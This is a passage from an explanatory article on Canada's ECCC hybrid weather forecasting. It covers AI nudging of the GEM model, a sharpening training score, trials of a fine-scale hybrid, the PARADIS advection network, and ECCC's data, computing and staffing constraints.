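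The claim about the blend is much stronger if it means a global physics-based model in daily use that AI nudges as it runs. ECMWF's upgrade two weeks before the Canadian launch kept IFS and AIFS as separate systems. Later that month, ECMWF told users that it had made no firm decisions about the scientific changes in the next major version of IFS. In March 2026, Su and colleagues described the Chinese global hybrid as a proof of concept. NOAA's system combines forecasts after they are finished, although its announcement also called a hybrid "first-of-its kind".

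ECCC also published the idea early, releasing *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* on 8 July 2024, about a year before ECMWF first described its own version. Other researchers were already connecting AI models to regional physics-based models in 2024, so Canada was first only in global forecasting. The operational claim is also limited to global forecasting, because Niu called the Shanghai hybrid an operational typhoon model in 2025, though the published tests covered only two past storms.

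## Trials of later versions and a fully Canadian AI model

The hybrid that ECCC launched in May 2026 barely improves forecasts for the first three days and only modestly improves forecasts of conditions near the ground. ECCC's scientists have an explanation for each weakness and have tested a fix for the short-range one.

Separovic and colleagues blame the short-range weakness mainly on the filter, which keeps GEML from influencing patterns narrower than about 2,200 km, and partly on GEML producing output only every six hours. They say the AI model needs more levels near the ground so that the system can nudge GEM there too.

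Because GEML blurs finer patterns, the scientists had to make it sharper before letting those patterns through the filter.

### A score that doesn't reward blur

The ordinary squared error at one scale is (1 − Γ)² + 2Γ(1 − ρ), where Γ is the strength of the patterns and ρ is their coherence. Misplaced patterns have a low ρ, and the penalty for them is smaller when Γ is low.

Subich and colleagues removed that discount with an adjusted score:

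adjusted error = (1 − Γ)² + 2 × max(Γ², 1) × (1 − ρ).

The expression max(Γ², 1) is the larger of Γ² and 1. It equals 1 for any forecast whose patterns are weaker than the real ones, so the penalty for misplacing a pattern is the same however faint the pattern is. The table gives both scores for patterns with a coherence of 0.5.

| Strength of the forecast's patterns (Γ) | Ordinary squared error | Adjusted error |
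|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pattern) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 (realistic) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

The network does best at half strength under the ordinary score and at full strength under the adjusted score, which also penalizes exaggerated patterns more heavily.

The adjusted score pushes the network to forecast a realistic storm, even though the forecast receives the full double penalty if the storm turns up somewhere else. The score doesn't make small patterns any more predictable.

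Subich and colleagues tried the score on GraphCast, starting from Google DeepMind's weights. The extra training took about 26 GPU-days, while similar models take roughly a GPU-year to train from scratch. In five-day forecasts for 2022, the effective resolution went from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different things. The original GraphCast has lost a quarter of its energy at 1,250 km. The sharpened model blurs only slightly at any scale, so 160 km is the scale below which it has too much energy.

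The scientists checked whether the network was adding the same meaningless texture to every map, which would make the extra detail useless. They took nine forecasts for the same moment, started at 12-hour intervals, and scored them as an ensemble. The forecasts differed from one another more than the original model's did, which identical texture would not have caused. Their score as an ensemble also improved, and the error of their average hardly changed.

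The sharpened model also corrected GraphCast's tendency to forecast tropical cyclones that were too weak. From June to September 2022, its cyclones were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and it predicted their positions as accurately as the original GraphCast did. Subich and colleagues caution that they haven't shown it behaves better in conditions unlike its training data, such as a future climate.

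### Nudging finer patterns

ECCC then sharpened GEML in a similar way. Starting from the version trained with squared error, which became the operational one, the scientists trained a copy for another 32,500 batches with the adjusted score. This reduced the width of the narrowest moving weather patterns that GEML shows at realistic strength from about 2,500 km to about 1,250 km. The sharpened GEML placed patterns of every width as accurately as the ordinary one until around day five, after which it began to place large patterns less accurately.

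Separovic and colleagues used the sharpened GEML to steer an experimental hybrid, with several other changes.

| Setting | Standard hybrid | Fine-scale hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Ordinary GEML | Sharpened GEML |
| Patterns nudged in full | Wider than 2,750 km | Wider than 1,000 to 1,500 km |
| Patterns not nudged | Narrower than 2,200 km | Narrower than 500 to 1,000 km |
| Height where nudging begins | About 1.5 km | About 0.5 km |
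| Height where it reaches full strength | About 3 km | About 1.5 km |
| Humidity nudged | No | Yes |

The settings give the fine-scale cut-offs as pairs of values joined by an arrow. This may mean that the filter becomes coarser as the forecast goes on and small patterns become less predictable.

The fine-scale hybrid's errors from day two to day five were 5 to 15% smaller than the old GDPS's throughout the lower atmosphere, in both January to March and June to September 2025. The scientists describe the short-range gains as "genuine" and not a product of blurring, but their slides don't include the evidence for this.

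The fine-scale hybrid also beat the standard one at short range, but Separovic and colleagues don't give a number for that advantage. It may be small, since ECMWF gained little from nudging finer patterns in its ensemble. ECCC also changed the AI weights, the filter, the heights and the treatment of humidity all at once, so the trial doesn't show how much each change contributed. Nudging humidity especially needs scrutiny because it worsened forecasts of cyclone strength in ECCC's earlier tests, and the 2025 results don't include cyclones.

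GEML's six-hourly output is a bigger limitation at these finer scales, because interpolating between outputs weakens short waves the most. Halfway between outputs, interpolation removes nearly half the strength of a 1,000 km wave travelling at 15 metres per second. With output every three hours, it would remove about 13%.

### Why one setting can't serve every lead time

At longer lead times, the fine-scale hybrid was less accurate than the standard one, with an RMSE up to 10% higher beyond day three in winter and beyond day six in summer. A 10% increase at day seven would cancel most or all of the research version's gain over the old GDPS in the 2022 tests.

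Part of the explanation is probably that small patterns become unpredictable after a few days. After that, nudging GEM toward GEML's small patterns replaces one set of misplaced patterns with another, and the errors can spread to larger scales.

The adjusted score leads the network to predict one outcome instead of averaging the possibilities, and by day five this makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate even at large scales. This effect can't fully explain the winter results, which worsen two days earlier.

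ECCC therefore plans to use both versions. The standard hybrid will continue to make the ten-day forecast. The sharpened GEML is a candidate for the separate 10 km global model, whose forecasts stop at 84 hours (three and a half days). In winter, the fine-scale hybrid starts to become less accurate than the standard one at around that point.

### Regional models in 2027, the ensemble in 2028

Separovic and colleagues hope to turn ECCC's two kilometre-scale models, the HRDPS and the Canadian Arctic Prediction System, into hybrids in 2027. The AI model would steer the 10 km model, which would then supply better large-scale forecasts at the boundaries of the two regional models. If that works, ECCC could also nudge the regional models' interiors toward the 10 km forecast. The scientists expect this nudging to be easy to switch on.

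This would bring AI into the detailed forecasts for today and tomorrow, which the launched hybrid barely affects. The government's promise of better short-term forecasts fits this plan better than the system that went live in May. But the published gains start at day two, and the HRDPS covers only about the first two days, so the benefit to its forecasts could be modest. In April the scientists were still adjusting the training and the nudging.

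The global ensemble is due to follow in 2028. It needs an AI model that can produce many different forecasts, and ECCC is evaluating Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of its own model, PARADIS. In a test on the summer of 2022, the scientists compared FourCastNet 3 with ECCC's existing ensemble by splitting the CRPS into reliability and resolution. Reliability measures whether events forecast with a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and resolution measures how well the forecasts distinguish one situation from another.

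FourCastNet 3's resolution was much better, an improvement the scientists call "spectacular". Its reliability was worse for the first three or four days because its forecasts were too alike. They all started from the same ERA5 analysis, whereas ECCC's ensemble starts from a set of different analyses. Varying FourCastNet 3's starting points should improve its reliability, but Separovic and colleagues expect this to reduce its resolution somewhat.

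ECCC also plans to use the same AI model for long-range forecasts, VOCM reported in June. The model will probably need substantial changes first. A forecast for next winter can't predict individual storms, so it relies on slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperatures and sea ice, which are not among GEML's inputs. There are also few examples to learn from, because the main part of GEML's training data covers only 37 years.

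### PARADIS and the movement of air

ECCC developed PARADIS with Canadian universities. Diaconescu, Caron and colleagues (2026) call it "fully Canadian" in *Bridging Physics and Machine Learning to Enhance Weather Forecasting at ECCC*. Like GEML, PARADIS is a neural network, but its structure is modelled on how the atmosphere works.

Most changes in the weather at a given place happen because the wind brings in different air. Meteorologists call this advection. *Learning to Advect* starts from a standard equation that separates it from everything else:

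∂q/∂t + (u · ∇)q = D(q) + R(q).

Here q is the properties of the air, such as temperature, and u is the wind. The first term is the change at a fixed place, and the second accounts for transport by the wind. D is mixing with the surrounding air, and R is local change, such as heating or condensation. PARADIS has separate components for transport, mixing and local change, and applies all three in each of its layers.

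The transport component works backwards. To find what will arrive at a point x after a time Δt, it calculates where that air is now:

departure point = x − u × Δt.

With a west wind of 25 metres per second, the air that will reach Winnipeg in six hours is now near Regina, about 540 km away. PARADIS looks up the values there and moves them to Winnipeg in one step. A conventional image-processing network passes information between neighbouring points, so moving it a long way takes many layers, and each layer can blur the pattern slightly.

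GEM also traces air backwards in this way. *Learning to Advect* cites André Robert for the classical technique. Robert became the first director of the Canadian Meteorological Centre in 1973, according to Corbeil and colleagues.

PARADIS converts the weather map into a larger set of abstract features, then learns which combinations to move and how fast, instead of moving temperature and humidity directly. These learned speeds needn't match the wind, because weather also travels in waves that move through the air. The fastest wave that matters for weather travels at about 50 metres per second, or 1,080 km in six hours. When the scientists plotted the departure points for one location, most lay within about that distance of it.

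The scientists showed the benefit in a simple experiment, training networks to move a smooth blob a set distance around the globe. Conventional networks with about 45,000 weights succeeded until the distance exceeded their reach, then failed badly. A single transport layer with 20 weights got only gradually worse as the distance grew. The task involves only transport, so it suits PARADIS perfectly, and real weather is a harder test.

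### How accurate PARADIS is

The scientists trained PARADIS on ERA5 from 1979 to 2019 and tested it on 2020 and 2022. The table gives errors in the 500 hPa height for 2022, converted to metres.

| Model | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | 4.0 | 12.2 | 27.6 | 76.9 |
| GraphCast | 4.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 |
| Aurora | 4.5 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 68.6 |
| ECMWF physics-based | 4.9 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 82.9 |

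PARADIS beats GraphCast by about 3% for the first three days, matches it at day five and trails it by about 3% at day ten. Because the AI models were trained on ERA5, scoring against it probably favours them over ECMWF's physics-based model, but it shouldn't much affect the comparison between PARADIS and GraphCast.

More importantly for a hybrid, PARADIS kept more of the strength of small patterns than GraphCast did and also placed them more accurately. Sharper forecasts usually lose some accuracy, as FourCastNet 3's did compared with GEML's. Aurora's lower error at day ten comes with heavy blurring, so it isn't clear that its forecasts are more useful at that range.

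PARADIS was slightly less accurate than GraphCast for temperatures near the ground, and it performed poorly at the highest atmospheric levels. For 91 tropical cyclones in 2020, it generally predicted tracks better than GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model, but the physics-based model had much smaller errors in storm strength. A hybrid would therefore still need GEM to predict storm strength.

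To find out which components mattered, the scientists retrained coarser versions of PARADIS, each with one component removed. Removing transport increased errors by far the most. The reduction in network size doesn't fully explain this, because the version without transport had 40 million weights and still made much larger errors than the version without the local-change component, which had only 32 million.

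Part of PARADIS's advantage may come from its training score, which grows with the square of large errors but only in proportion to small ones. In the coarser version, this score did as well as or better than ordinary squared error, with the clearest gain in near-ground temperature after day four.

### Has PARADIS replaced GEML?

In September 2025, Corbeil and colleagues wrote that PARADIS was "on track to replace AI Spectral Nudging method by end of 2026". By early December 2026, ECCC had not announced this change, and the May launch used GEML.

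Taken literally, the slide means that PARADIS would replace the nudging method itself, so ECCC would run an AI model without GEM. That seems unlikely to happen soon. In its launch backgrounder, ECCC calls current AI models unsuitable for operational needs because they predict too few variables, and *Learning to Advect* leaves more variables to future work. ECCC also plans to extend nudging to more systems in 2027 and 2028.

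Replacing GEML inside the hybrid would be much easier, because GEM needs only winds and temperatures from the AI model. PARADIS looks like a good candidate, since it is sharper than GraphCast and at least as accurate up to day five. But it loses accuracy relative to GraphCast toward day ten, and the standard hybrid's main strength is in the second half of the forecast. The published tests also started PARADIS from ERA5. In daily use it would start from ECCC's analyses, and it would probably need further training on them, as GEML did. The most direct evidence would be forecasts from GEM nudged toward PARADIS, but ECCC hasn't published any.

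### Whose code and whose data

The launch backgrounder calls GEML "a Canadian AI forecast model" and also credits GraphCast. Both are fair, since ECCC trained the weights for a network that Google DeepMind designed.

| | GEML | PARADIS |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | Google DeepMind | ECCC and university partners |
| Main training data | ERA5, from ECMWF | ERA5, from ECMWF |
| Later training data | ECMWF's analyses, then ECCC's | None in the published version |
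| Who trained it | ECCC | ECCC and university partners |

ECCC's dependence on Google poses little risk to the daily forecast. ECCC has its own copy of the code and its own weights, so GEML would keep working if DeepMind withdrew GraphCast. The greater risk is to future improvements. ECCC got a modern AI model quickly because DeepMind chose to publish one, but neither DeepMind nor any other company has to publish the next. PARADIS gives ECCC a design that its own staff understand and can change.

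The sharpened GEML should also be free of the licence terms on DeepMind's weights, which still apply to the sharpened GraphCast.

"Fully Canadian" is a slight exaggeration even for PARADIS. One of the 11 people who wrote *Learning to Advect* works at the University of Rochester in New York, and the team used Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to help with coding. PARADIS's code is public, in a repository under WxAlliance's name. WxAlliance is a project that combines machine learning with traditional models to help governments and emergency responders prepare for extreme conditions, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Transforming weather forecasting in Canada*.

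The reliance on European data is more fundamental than the reliance on Google's code, and PARADIS doesn't reduce the reliance on data. *Learning to Advect* lists dependence on biases in the training data among the model's limitations. If ERA5 has systematic errors in temperature over the Arctic, where there are few measurements, PARADIS and GEML will both have learned them. Training on Canadian analyses can correct some of these errors, but GEML had only five years of them, compared with 37 years of ERA5 data.

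Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC) could produce its own equivalent of ERA5, but in its AI roadmap it says only that it will need to assess whether investing in its own training data is worthwhile. It might not be, because ERA5 is already available and of high quality, and national weather services have always relied on one another's measurements. A Canadian reconstruction would be most valuable if ECCC had reason to think it could describe Canada's weather better than ERA5 does.

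ECCC publishes much of its own work in return, including GEML's weights. The Meteorological Service of Canada suspended the release of GEML's forecast data in April 2026 but planned to resume it once the model became operational. It described the data as useful for comparing AI weather models.

### Computers, staff and the AI roadmap

When Environment and Climate Change Canada (ECCC, 2024) published the roadmap, it didn't have the computers to develop a large AI model. DeepMind had used 32 accelerator-months for GraphCast's final round of training, equivalent to 32 AI chips running for a month. ECCC called that level of commitment "impossible" with its own equipment. The system it had installed in 2022 had 16 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Corbeil and colleagues. Even if those were as fast as DeepMind's, the training would have occupied all of them for two months, leaving none for other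 projects or for the failed attempts that precede a successful design.

Since then, the latest upgrade has given ECCC 216 newer Nvidia H100 chips, plus 40 for other environmental research. Training PARADIS took only about 0.35 GPU-years, or roughly eight days on 16 H100s, and the model makes a ten-day forecast in 35 seconds. ECCC now has enough computing power to train a competitive model, discard it and try again.

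The chips are still foreign, and another department, Shared Services Canada, runs the supercomputers. The roadmap suggests renting cloud computers for some training and early development. This would reduce the load on the government's machines but make ECCC more reliant on outside suppliers.

ECCC expects to replace its supercomputer around 2028 and has been preparing the purchase since 2023. Corbeil and colleagues say one of the difficulties is uncertainty about how many GPUs ECCC will need. Physics-based models such as GEM run mostly on conventional processors, while AI models need GPUs. Buying too few GPUs will limit ECCC's AI research for years, but if it buys too many, GEM may run short of computing power while it is still producing the official forecast.

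The roadmap proposed that ECCC retrain published AI models on its own data instead of starting from scratch. In January 2024 the department rated hybrid atmospheric models as critical but said it needed more staff before work on them could begin. Only six months later, its scientists released the study that led to the current system, and they later trained GEML from scratch.

Staffing may be a harder problem than computing. The roadmap predicts that AI specialists will be hard to recruit and keep because private companies compete for them. ECCC's progress so far has depended heavily on a small group. Christopher Subich, for instance, retrained GraphCast on Canadian analyses, led the work on the adjusted score and helped develop both the hybrid and PARADIS. The roadmap calls for wider staff training and predicts that AI will be a common tool throughout ECCC's forecasting by 2030.
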